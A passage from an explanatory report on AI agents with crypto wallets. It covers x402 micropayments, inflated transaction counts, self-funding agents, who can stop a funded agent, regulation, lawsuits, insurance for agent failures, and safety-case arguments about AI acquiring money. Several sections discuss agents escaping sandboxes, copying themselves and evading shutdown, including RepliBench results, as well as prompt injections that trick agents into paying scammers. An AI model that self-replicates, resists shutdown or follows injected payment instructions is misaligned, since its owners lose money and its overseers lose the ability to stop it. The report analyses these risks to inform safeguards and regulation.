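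Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected two days after Wen announced the project. He thinks it is harmful to lengthen the time between an agent's actions and a person's response to them. ForkLog also quotes him as writing that, for now, "you're generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people". Wen argues for openness, but that doesn't ensure a quick response, because people can read an agent's code without checking what it does each day. Christopher wants more such experiments, but in controlled settings.

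### Which motives survive a crash

Profit from tokens depends most on high prices. By the third quarter of 2026, Virtuals earned almost nothing from curve taxes and launch fees, although a change in how it launches tokens explains part of the fall. The profit motive remains, since in February 2026 strangers created a coin for Lobstar Wilde within hours.

Curiosity and convenience held up much better as motives after the crash. The Polish experiment had no token, and Wen announced automaton more than a year after prices peaked. Companies released most of their wallet products for agents in 2026. People also still funded agents for entertainment, at least when there was an event to join, as with DX Terminal Pro about a year after the crash.

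### How an x402 payment works

Apart from tokens, agents mostly buy data and online services. The article *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much* gives several examples. Firecrawl collects text from web pages for one cent per query, Browserbase rents out browser sessions, and Freepik generates images. Sales teams use StableEnrich, a service whose agents pay a few cents per request for information about potential customers.

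Card fees make such small purchases impractical. Stripe's standard American rate for online card payments is 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, according to Jin and colleagues, so the fee on a one-cent query would be about 30 times the price. The web's designers had planned for small payments. In 1997 they reserved the code 402, "Payment Required", according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. Almost nobody used it until Coinbase and Cloudflare developed x402, which launched in May 2025.

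Suppose Ana's agent needs the text of a web page, and a seller charges one cent for it.

1. The agent's software asks the seller's server for the text.
2. The server replies with the code 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The wallet signs a message that authorises a transfer of 0.01 USDC from Ana's address to the seller's. No money has moved yet.
4. The software repeats its request with the signed message attached.
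5. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, posts the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
6. The server sends the text.

The facilitator never holds Ana's money or her key, as the crypto firm Galaxy points out. It can't redirect the payment, because the signature covers the amount and the recipient. Ana doesn't need an account with the seller, so her agent can buy one page from a site she has never heard of.

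A seller who sends the text before the payment goes through may never receive the cent. Jin and colleagues found projects that fixed this by holding back the service until the payment had gone through. If the text turns out to be useless, Ana can't reverse her payment through x402.

### How many of the buyers are agents?

In June 2026 the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis reported that x402 had passed 100 million transactions on Base. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* calls them "agentic transactions" and says the total grew from almost nothing in about nine months. But x402 doesn't require a language model, and a ten-line script that buys a weather report every minute follows the same steps and leaves the same record as an AI agent.

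Other counts cover different networks and periods. Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying* (2026), published by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, gives one. Visa's count, made with the data firm Artemis, leaves out payments that Artemis identified as tests or wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to inflate the numbers. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) covers only August 2026.

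| Source | Networks | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana, Polygon | From May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.64 million | $639,049 |
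| Bitquery | Five networks, without Solana | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Bitquery's total is so large because it includes every payment that uses the same kind of signed message as x402, whether or not x402 was involved. About 88 per cent of the money went through one program on the Arbitrum network that moves USDC between blockchains. The median transfer was 749 dollars, and these transfers were unrelated to agents buying data.

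The number of payments is easy to inflate because facilitators pay the network fees, so someone can pay themselves a million times at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about 355,583 dollars, or a quarter of a cent each. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times and then stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. Another operator gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 dollars each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98 per cent of the money to the operator.

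BeInCrypto reports that x402's average daily transactions fell from about 731,000 in December 2025 to about 57,000 in February 2026. Four Pillars (2026) argues that the quality of the activity improved despite the decline, citing Artemis's estimate that the artificial share of transactions had fallen from about 90 per cent to between 20 and 30 per cent.

Two repeating patterns made up 83 per cent of the tiny payments that Bitquery attributed to agents in August. In one, a wallet on Base paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days. In the other, a few hundred addresses on Polygon sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. The Base wallet could be a real customer buying a lot of data, but one customer would not be evidence of a broad market. Excluding both patterns leaves about 2.2 million payments a month.

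According to Bitquery, agents moved about $57,000 on Base and Polygon in August. This figure must be too low, because the one-cent payments on Polygon alone add up to that much. The wallet on Base paid about 0.7 cents each time, which would add roughly another $55,000 a month.

Hodge made the most direct attempt to separate agents from other software. He first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million in payments. His looser test counted a buyer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required activity over several months and either payments to more than one seller or an entry in a public registry of agents.

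By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the remaining money, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. Hodge acknowledges that he may have missed agents that buy a single service at a fixed price. Ana's agent would fail both tests if it only bought one-cent pages. But a script that buys from several shops could pass, so even the lower figure may include ordinary software.

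Hodge found that much of the spending on Base in late 2025 was speculative and looked like people creating memecoins. One payment program dominated spending in the first half of 2026, and AI services became more prominent again in the middle of the year. He estimates that agents now spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402.

Most sellers earn very little. Bitquery found 54,383 addresses that received a payment on Base in August, and the median address earned $2.50. Of the roughly 1,300 sellers that received at least ten payments in July, about three quarters were still trading in August, so a small group of businesses does seem to last.

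### Luna's tips and prizes

Some agents pay people or other agents. Four Pillars reports that Luna sent its own token, LUNA, to users who listed a Base wallet in their Twitter profiles. Solana Compass, a crypto directory, dates the first tip to 26 October 2024 and says Luna paid another agent, STIX, a dollar per image for artwork, but it doesn't cite evidence for either detail.

Luna also chose the winners of a competition called #LunaMuralChallenge and paid them from its wallet. *AI agents* calls this the first time an AI hired humans for a crypto reward. "Hired" overstates it, because people who enter a competition work without knowing whether they will be paid. The tips also cost Luna's creators little, just as the student could give away HomeworkCoins she had made for free. As with other agents, a payment from Luna's wallet doesn't prove that the model chose the recipient.

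Solana Compass claims that Luna earned about 1.2 million dollars a month in tips from fans. That would be nearly twice what Jin and colleagues counted for all x402 payments on Base in 30 days. The claim is weak evidence that Luna covered its own costs, because Solana Compass gives no source or wallet address to check.

### Agents that have to cover their own costs

Wen's automaton is meant to pay for its own existence. Conway Research's project description, *automaton*, presents it as an agent that needs no human operator and "stops existing" if it cannot pay. According to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*, each copy creates an Ethereum wallet when it starts and has tools for running commands on a computer and sending transactions.

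According to Christopher, the software checks the wallet's balance at regular intervals, spends less when the balance is low, and stops running when it reaches zero. To keep running, it can rent servers and language models from Conway Cloud, which takes stablecoins and doesn't require an account or identification.

In February 2026 Wen said that thousands of automatons were running, but he was paying for many of them himself. He said he loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents used them up within minutes, and he had reached the limits of his credit cards. He was vague about what the agents earned, and said that those with profitable strategies wouldn't reveal them. Secrecy is reasonable in trading, where a copied strategy stops working, but it also makes his claim impossible to check.

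The best evidence from a user is vmxd's *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, about a 14-day run in which an agent completed 276 goals and earned nothing. vmxd doesn't name the software, but its advertised purpose closely matches automaton's. The goals included "Create live proposal batch #265" and compiling lists of possible customers, none of whom had asked for anything. vmxd praises the code and blames the idea, arguing that a wallet lets an agent spend money but doesn't bring it customers.

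Other attempts did earn something. In *My AI Agent Finally Made Money*, agenthustler (2026) ran Claude Sonnet on a small server and told it to earn money, and it made $6.74 after 41 days and more than 200 runs. According to samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog post written in an agent's name, the agent earned $50 by building a bot for one client. Two publishing sites then suspended its accounts, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids.

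| Agent | Length of run | Cost | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one vmxd describes | 14 days | $39.26 | $0 |
| The Polish developer's | About a month | About $300 | $1.11 |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | About $2,370 | $50 |
| agenthustler's | 41 days | Not published | $6.74 |

Together, the three agents with known costs earned about two cents for every dollar spent on them. The Polish developer's wallet balance rose from $21.50 to $22.61, but only because the developer paid for the server separately. None of these agents came close to covering its costs from customers, and Wen hasn't published evidence that any automaton did.

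Enterprise DNA reports that a Japanese team gave six agents 600 dollars each, and that five ran out of money while the sixth, called Sami, was still running five months later. It warns that the story comes from a single thread on X. Sami may be samiopenlife, since their names and ways of seeking work are similar. If so, 600 dollars would have lasted only 20 days at the 30 dollars a day that samiopenlife spent, so somebody must have kept adding money.

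Better models might not fix this. The Polish developer's agent submitted work for 50 bounties, which are tasks with a posted reward, and nobody rejected any of it. It won first place twice, once against 128 entrants, but it lacked buyers. On 21 August the developer counted 15,155 services listed in an x402 registry. Their sales over 30 days came to about 32,000 dollars, and 68 per cent of that went to one seller of gift cards. The developer concedes that one agent run by one person is a small test.

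### From experiments to ordinary products

With the products released in 2026, the user supplies the money and the agent saves them some work, without having to earn enough to cover its own costs. Trust Wallet released its Agent Kit in March. According to OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions*, the kit lets agents make real transactions on more than 25 blockchains under rules the user sets. In June MetaMask introduced its agent wallet, with the cover of up to 10,000 dollars described earlier.

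Coinbase for Agents followed on 11 June. Riley (2026), in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*, describes a separate account that a user connects to an assistant. The agent can trade from its own isolated portfolio or from the user's main balance. It can also pay for services through x402, so it might buy a few cents' worth of data, summarise it and trade on the result. At launch it could trade derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset's price and which can magnify losses. Coinbase said exact rules on trade size and total spending would come soon, so cautious users had good reason to choose the isolated portfolio.

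On 11 November EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* reported that Base had added a way for agents to receive, transfer and spend money.

These launches make it easier to give an agent money, but they are little evidence of how many people do. Reports on the Trust Wallet, Coinbase and Base products give no user numbers or balances, and MetaMask's 10,000 dollars is a limit on compensation, not an estimate of what its users' agents hold. The closest public figure is the 16,892 buyer addresses that Jin and colleagues found on Base in 30 days, but one person can have hundreds of addresses.

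User approval also limits what agents buy. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* points out that approving a payment by hand can cost more than the payment itself, yet many wallets still require it. Users who don't want to confirm every one-cent purchase must rely on a spending limit instead.

Coinbase cites projections that agents could handle about 20 per cent of online shopping by 2030. x402's small sales so far are a poor guide to whether that will happen. Visa distinguishes tiny payments between programs from ordinary-priced purchases that agents make for people, such as flights, and expects many of the latter to stay on cards. An agent that books a flight with its user's card doesn't need a crypto wallet, and the purchase doesn't appear in blockchain counts.

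## Can a funded agent be stopped, and who answers for its losses?

The agents that tried to cover their own costs relied on people who kept adding money, and those people could end the experiment by stopping. An agent is harder to stop if it already has plenty of money and its creator has disappeared, lost the passwords or refuses to help. Other people can still intervene, because the agent also needs a computer, a language model and someone who will accept its money.

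### Who can act when the creator can't

Suppose Leila rents a server for a trading agent, gives it 20,000 dollars in USDC and 5 ether, and then loses all her passwords. A scammer has tricked the agent into sending him 100 dollars in USDC every hour, so the USDC will run out in a little over eight days.

If Leila used a wallet company such as Coinbase, the company could refuse the payments. Coinbase already blocks transfers that fail its sanctions checks, but the scammer's address probably isn't on a sanctions list, so the company would have to decide to overrule a customer it can't reach. If the agent's own program contains the key, there is no wallet company that could refuse the payments.

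The company that rents out the server can switch it off without Leila's passwords, which stops the payments at once. But the ledger shows only the wallet's address, so someone first has to find out which company runs the server. Switching it off doesn't return any money. The company might be able to recover an ordinary key from the machine's disk and give it to Leila, but not a key sealed in a TEE.

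The model provider can stop the agent by closing its account, because the agent can't choose actions without a model. This works until the agent's software connects to a different provider. It doesn't work if the agent runs a downloaded model on its own server, because the company that published the model can't take it back.

Crypto businesses depend heavily on such suppliers. Wu (2026) reports in *Where AI meets blockchain*, a University of Cambridge analysis, that an outage at Amazon's cloud division in October 2025 took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other crypto platforms within minutes. Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running through every cloud outage that year. An ordinary agent can also go down when a supplier does, even though its money is on a blockchain that almost never stops.

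Circle, which issues USDC, could freeze the agent's 20,000 dollars without knowing where the agent runs or who created it, but it couldn't freeze its ether, which has no issuer. Some dollar stablecoins, such as DAI, have a more decentralised design than USDC. A scam costing 100 dollars an hour might not get Circle's attention within eight days. A freeze would also lock out Leila if she found her passwords.

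Finally, the scammer may want ordinary money, and an exchange can hold his coins and ask who he is. In 2013 FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that fights money laundering, classed businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. As Allen and colleagues explain, regulation has therefore concentrated on the points where people convert between crypto and ordinary money. This helps more against the scammer than against the agent, which can buy data and computing with crypto and may never need ordinary money.

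When an agent's creator is gone, switching off its server is the most complete remedy, provided someone can find the server. A freeze is the best way to reach the agent's money, but it works only on the part held in stablecoins whose issuers can freeze them.

### Unstoppable autonomous agents

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for an AI agent that nobody can shut down. They note that such an agent might also have a crypto wallet, social media accounts and other tools, but their definition doesn't require money. A wallet would help the agent keep running, because somebody has to pay for the computers it uses.

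They say someone could deploy such an agent on purpose, perhaps to do harm. An agent that provides an ordinary service could also escape its sandbox, the closed environment in which its developers run it, and copy itself elsewhere.

They don't claim that any exists, but they write that the necessary capabilities are "already emerging and improving rapidly". One piece of evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete by themselves. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

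The survey also cites tests of whether models can copy themselves. In one, existing models created a separate working copy on the same machine. In another, models completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers but not the whole process, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. The second test used models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 can do. It still suggests that identity checks by companies that rent out servers are worth keeping. Conway Cloud, which sells servers to automaton agents, doesn't check identities.

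The survey suggests safeguards for blockchain agents in general. Spending caps and limits on how often an agent can pay would restrict it in advance. Circuit breakers would suspend its permissions if it began spending unusually fast or departed from its declared behaviour, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. A circuit breaker on Leila's wallet could have cut off the scammer while she was still looking for her passwords. Allen and colleagues don't think reputation scores are enough, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and its operator may be anonymous.

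Anyone who deploys a harmful agent on purpose would leave such limits out of its wallet. The limits would have to be built into the services the agent uses, and it could avoid services that have them. The survey offers no remedy for agents that nobody can shut down. It lists as an open research question how to detect and stop them on a decentralised network where no single party has the authority to intervene.

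### Switching off the server

For all the agents with wallets described so far, it seems that whoever controls the computer an agent runs on can switch the agent off. Even TEE_HEE, whose creators gave up control of its passwords and key, ran on one machine that they could unplug.

But an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone switches it off. If it takes a week to find Leila's server, the scammer will already have 16,800 dollars, and nobody can reverse the payments. The search could take much longer if the server is in another country, or if several copies of the agent run on different networks.

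Waiting for the agent to run out of money may not work either. The ether that AIXBT lost would have paid for nearly ten years of running samiopenlife's agent, which cost 30 dollars a day.

### Who owns the money and answers for the agent

An AI agent has no legal status, so it can't own the contents of its wallet. They belong to a person or an organisation, which may be the creator, a company that operates the agent or, if the project's terms give them ownership, the token holders. This is why Truth Terminal's assets needed a foundation to hold them.

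Wu writes that existing regulation can hold a known company responsible for losses when it deploys an agent. But he considers responsibility unresolved when anonymous developers run an agent on a decentralised network, with users all over the world.

Allen and colleagues think the difficulty is deciding who operates such an agent. In 2019 FinCEN extended the money transmitter category to mixers, services that obscure where coins came from. Prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands then brought cases over the mixer Tornado Cash. According to the survey, they argued that keeping the service going amounted to running a regulated business, rather than merely having written its code. This distinction is hard to apply to an agent that sets up and runs services by itself, because its creator may have done nothing since launch and nobody else may be directing it.

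The survey mentions a proposal to give blockchain systems legal personality, as companies have. A victim could then sue the agent itself, but could recover no more than the wallet held. A court couldn't collect even that if nobody had the key.

### Rules for agents that trade for others

The most specific American guidance comes from FINRA, which supervises brokerage firms. Its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025 discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

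FINRA's chapter on generative AI, *GenAI*, explains that existing rules are "technologically neutral" and apply to AI as they do to any other tool. For example, Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a reasonable system for supervising its business. A broker whose agent buys the wrong shares for a client therefore can't escape its duties by blaming the software.

FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended or authorised, and take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. It also warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. It suggests that brokerage firms consider where a person should check the agent's work, how to record its actions and how to restrict them. These suggestions don't apply to Ana, who isn't a broker and trades only her own money.

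FINRA's follow-up of 27 January 2026 adds that agents lack human judgment and tacit knowledge, the know-how people rarely write down, according to Orrick's summary, *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). In the follow-up, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert points out that "agent" ordinarily means someone with authority to act for a person or organisation. An AI agent often does act for someone, but it can't be sued if it exceeds its authority.

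The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has said less. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that CFTC chairman Michael Selig promised a "grounded" approach that considers the risks, and asked the industry for comments. The CFTC's oversight is relevant because Coinbase for Agents let agents trade derivatives from the start.

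Wu reports that in March 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC set out five categories of token and classed 16 tokens as digital commodities. The European Union's crypto-asset regulation, MiCA, has been in operation since late 2024 and classifies tokens by their economic substance.

MiCA also requires companies to have authorisation to manage crypto portfolios for clients, which would presumably cover a company that uses an agent to do it. But its preamble excludes fully decentralised services that have no intermediary. Wu notes that the people who wrote the rules for cryptocurrency did not anticipate software that makes payments with no human involved. An agent whose creator has abandoned it could fall outside the rules.

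### Lawsuits over agents' tokens

The largest lawsuit concerned ai16z, which renamed itself ElizaOS. In April 2026 Burwick Law filed a federal class action in New York against the founder, Shaw Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), the suit accused them of marketing the project as a fund managed by an independent AI agent while Walters and other insiders controlled it. It also alleged that they diluted holders' stakes when the old token was exchanged for a new one.

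The complaint's evidence included an article from October 2024, the month of the launch. Claim Depot's *ai16z class action alleges founders faked AI agent* says that in this article the news site Protos reported that people were operating the supposedly autonomous agent. Blockchain records couldn't show whether this was true, but a trial might have, since a court can order a company to hand over its messages and logs.

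In August 2026 Walters announced that the team had settled without a trial by handing over its remaining treasury and available funds. He called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it. He declared the token dead, said the foundation was winding down and promised never to link a token to Eliza again.

The Block doesn't give the size of the settlement, but it was probably tiny compared with the holders' losses. Yu and colleagues found $138,957 under the project's management in November 2025. A settlement of that size, split equally among the 323,320 wallets in their study, would have paid 43 cents to each. The holders who received money got it by suing, and the case did not establish whether the token gave them any right to the treasury.

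A second proposed class action, *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), began in the same court on 9 February 2026 against Jeffy Yu and Agustin "Tint" Cortes. Yu is known as the developer of Zerebro, one of the 11 agent projects in the profit study, so the case is probably about that agent's token.

Suing the platform where a token trades may be harder. On 2 March 2026 a New York judge dismissed a class action against the creator of a decentralised exchange over "scam tokens" issued by unidentified third parties, according to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators*. The ruling may protect launchpads less, because a launchpad such as Virtuals creates the token itself and collects a tax on trades.

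No US regulator appears to have brought a case over the token or treasury of a real AI agent. The closest are two SEC cases announced on 29 September 2026 and described in Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). In one, the defendants allegedly promoted "AI-generated trading signals" with 98 per cent accuracy but had no genuine trading platform. In the other, they allegedly rented out AI trading bots that did not exist. Both are ordinary fraud cases in which AI was part of the sales pitch.

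### A protocol for paying users back

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposed the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which sets out in advance who pays if an agent fails. The team includes researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and two universities, as well as people from Virtuals and the start-up T54, which would benefit if more people trusted agents with money.

ARS distinguishes between two kinds of job. If an agent only produces something, such as a set of slides, the customer risks no more than the fee, but if it handles the customer's money, the customer could lose much more. In the paper's example, a man called Andy wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars.

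1. Andy's assistant, itself an AI agent, offers another company's agent a fee of 50 cents. The company's agent asks for 2 dollars, and both sides sign the agreed terms.
2. The assistant puts the 2 dollars into escrow, an account that pays out only if the job succeeds.
3. An underwriter, which takes on risk for a price as an insurer does, offers to cover the 10 dollars. It asks Andy for a premium of 20 cents and the company for a deposit of 1 dollar.
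4. The company's agent receives the 10 dollars, exchanges them and submits the bank's receipt.
5. An evaluator checks the receipt against the terms. If the job succeeded, the company gets its fee and its deposit back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back, and the underwriter pays for a loss the policy covers, up to a limit. The company may lose its deposit.

If Andy doesn't want to pay the premium or the company refuses to make the deposit, Andy must sign a statement accepting the whole risk before the job can go ahead. If the job is insured, the 10 dollars move only if the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter approve. A stranger who fooled the assistant would still need approval from Andy or the underwriter.

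The protection is expensive in this example, since Andy pays $2.20 to exchange $10. The amounts are only illustrative, but somebody has to pay for the evaluator and the underwriter, which makes cover hard to justify for the one-cent purchases that agents make through x402.

ARS also wouldn't have covered most of the documented losses. In the cases of Lobstar Wilde, AIXBT and Grok's wallet, no customer had hired an agent under agreed terms. The closest fit is Cobo's user, whose agent placed a $2 bet at an unfamiliar address. ARS also requires a company to sign the terms and make a deposit, so it wouldn't help the victims of an anonymous agent.

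MetaMask already promises to cover some losses, and a company that deploys an agent can be legally responsible for it. Lichtenberg (2026) therefore goes too far in the Fortune article *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* by writing that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent loses their money. But few users have a promise as specific as the one ARS would give Andy.

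### Why the risk is hard to price

Hua and colleagues leave the pricing of cover to outside models. According to Lichtenberg, they acknowledge that building accurate models will be the main bottleneck.

An underwriter breaks even, before its own costs, when

premium = chance of failure × loss per failure

If a failure costs Andy all 10 dollars and the underwriter can keep the company's 1 dollar deposit, the underwriter loses 9 dollars. A premium of 20 cents covers the underwriter's expected loss if the agent fails about 2.2 per cent of the time. If it fails 5 per cent of the time, the premium should be 45 cents.

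Car insurers can estimate the chance of a crash from decades of records, but agents have short histories, and an update can make those histories useless. Bankr's agent, for example, lost its protection against messages from Grok when developers rewrote its software. Attackers also adapt. An agent that has refused 481 attempts to trick it may fall for the next one, and attackers will try harder if the agent handles more money.

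The most serious difficulty is that many agents can fail at once. Suppose an underwriter collects 200 dollars in premiums to cover 1,000 customers like Andy, each with a 2.2 per cent chance of failure. If the failures are independent, 13 to 31 customers will usually fail, and payouts will average about 198 dollars. But if all 1,000 agents use the same model and one message fools them all, the underwriter owes 9,000 dollars after keeping the deposits.

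This worry is realistic. In DX Terminal Pro, nearly half of the vaults bought the same coin within an hour. Covering agents that run on different models would help, but perhaps not by much. Allen and colleagues point out that different models tend to fail in similar ways, and that messages written to get around one model's safeguards often work on others.

Insurance could also attract fraud. Andy could secretly help a friend trick the agent into sending the friend Andy's 10 dollars, then claim the loss from the underwriter. An evaluator who saw only the receipt and the agent's log would find a genuine prompt injection. The underwriter could require a larger deposit or cover only part of the loss, but either would make the insurance less attractive to honest customers.

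## Does a harmful AI still need to acquire money first?

A policy like Andy's covers money that an agent loses, but not harm that the agent might do to people by spending money. Some AI safety researchers worry more about that harm. One reason to think an AI system couldn't do enormous harm is that it has no money and no easy way to get any. Agents with wallets are an exception, but how much they weaken the argument depends on how much they can actually spend and how much it would cost to cause the harm.

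### How to argue that an AI system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. The aerospace, nuclear and car industries have long used safety cases, and leading AI developers now refer to them in their safety policies (Feakins, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one could look like for advanced AI. The developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe while the system is in use is below some limit, such as 0.1 per cent, and a regulator or industry committee checks the reasoning. A catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

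Clymer and colleagues sort arguments that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe into four kinds and compare them to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or a person who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security company may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). An inability argument claims that the AI system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

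More recent work mostly keeps this meaning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates a system that can't cause harm from one that can but is under control. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". It also puts trained refusals under the same heading, which is confusing because a model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it.

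To make an inability argument, a developer asks a red team, whose job is to look for dangerous uses, to list ways the system could cause a catastrophe. The red team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe and easier than the dangerous plans. If the model fails them even after extra training on human demonstrations, it presumably can't carry out those plans either. The developer must also argue that the model will keep failing while people use it, and that the red team hasn't missed a plan that others would find.

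### The argument about money

In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, AI systems earn money and copy themselves across the internet until they have "significant financial resources", which they use to acquire destructive power. The proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Clymer and colleagues don't spell out the full argument, but it would go roughly like this:

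1. Causing a catastrophe takes a lot of money.
2. The AI system starts with almost none.
3. It can't obtain enough.
4. Therefore it can't cause a catastrophe.

Giving agents wallets doesn't affect the claim that a catastrophe takes a lot of money, but that claim was never true of every plan. Clymer and colleagues give two other examples in which the AI system spends nothing. In one, terrorists ask a chatbot how to make a biological weapon and pay any costs themselves. In the other, an AI system breaks into a laboratory's servers and steals a more powerful model. The argument that a harmful AI must acquire money first can rule out only plans in which the AI system itself has to pay for something.

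The claim that an AI system starts with almost nothing is now false for some agents. Lobstar Wilde got $50,000 worth of SOL before it had done anything. The argument also has a problem with agents that have no money yet, because it has to hold in every realistic setting, and these now include a user giving an agent $50,000. Testing a model before release can't rule out that a user will fund it later. A model's abilities usually change slowly enough for a developer to test it again, but a user can fund an agent in a minute.

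The claim that an AI system can't obtain enough money is also weaker than it was. Developers have mostly tested whether models can earn money or get past identity checks. The best-known tests come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its paper *RepliBench* describes 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, including obtaining money. On 15 of the 20, the best of the seven models AISI tested in 2025 had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

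All the models failed a test that required them to fool a simple identity check with a fake selfie and a matching fake ID. AISI concluded that the models would struggle to use the ordinary financial system "without human enablers". Anyone who gives an agent a funded wallet is such an enabler, and the agent needs no ID to spend the money. AISI also expected models to do much better on this test as image generators improved, so identity checks may already be a weaker barrier than they were at the time of the test.

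The models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Real people have also given to AI systems. Strangers sent coins to Truth Terminal's wallet because of its posts, and others gave Lobstar Wilde 5 per cent of a new token within hours. Neither system had to hack anything or do paid work. But people chose which of Truth Terminal's posts appeared, and the donors mostly gave coins that had cost them nothing to create. These cases show that an AI system can attract gifts, but it's much less clear that it can attract gifts it could use.

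### How much of the money an agent can use

A wallet's reported value says little about what an agent could buy with it. A better estimate is

usable money = nominal value × share the agent can sign for × share that can be sold

The nominal value is what the assets are worth at the latest market price. The share the agent can sign for is the part it could send anywhere without needing a person's approval or hitting a limit. The share that can be sold is the part of the nominal value the agent would receive if it sold everything.

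The LOBSTAR tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away had a nominal value of $441,788. The agent could sign for all of them, but the man who received them got only about 9 per cent of that when he sold them:

$441,788 × 1 × 0.09 ≈ $40,000

Nearly all of the agent's SOL could be sold at the market price, so it has to be counted separately from its LOBSTAR. The $50,000 in SOL that Nik Pash put in was probably worth more in practice than the $441,788 in LOBSTAR.

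The table applies the formula to other cases described earlier.

| Case | Nominal value | Share the agent could sign for | Share that could be sold | Usable money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde's LOBSTAR | $441,788 | All | About 9% | About $40,000 |
| The ether AIXBT sent | $106,200 | All | Nearly all | About $106,000 |
| Truth Terminal, January 2025 | $43 million | None | Probably little | None |
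| DX Terminal Pro deposits | Over $6.1 million | None outside the game | Most of the ether | None outside the game |
| ai16z at its peak | $22.96 million | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Truth Terminal had by far the largest fortune, but people held the keys. The agents in DX Terminal Pro controlled real ether but could only buy and sell 12 memecoins, so they couldn't have rented a server or paid an accomplice. The ai16z agent had about 2.3 million dollars if it could sign for everything and sell a tenth of it, but nothing if people signed every trade.

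### Why the wallets may not matter much

Judging by the table, wallets seem to have made little difference so far. The largest confirmed amount of usable money is about 106,000 dollars, and in that case an intruder was directing the agent. Big treasuries also didn't last. ai16z's fell by more than 99 per cent in less than a year, so an agent that planned to use it later would have had very little left.

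These sums may be trivial next to what an AI would have to spend to cause a catastrophe, but it's hard to find an estimate of that cost. Clymer and colleagues don't say how much money they mean by "significant financial resources", and their billions of dollars in damage measures the harm, not the spending needed to cause it. To do a billion dollars of damage with AIXBT's ether, an agent would have had to cause about $9,400 of damage for every dollar it spent. This is conceivable for malicious software, which costs little to copy, but much less so for a plan that needs laboratories, equipment and staff.

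Money also doesn't keep an agent running if someone turns off its computer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the lowest, a person supplies the agent's accounts and computing. At the second, the agent earns enough to pay its own costs, but a company can still stop it by shutting down its server. The agent becomes hard to stop only at the third level, when it can start copies of itself on other companies' machines. At the fourth, it can also adapt its own code and methods when conditions change.

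No agent is known to have stayed at even the second level for long. Qu and colleagues write that there is limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long periods. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance jobs in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard. That figure is probably out of date, but the agents that tried to cover their own costs in 2026 also did badly. In AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, models did best at simplified versions of the early steps of copying themselves, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up copies and keep them running.

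### Why they may matter

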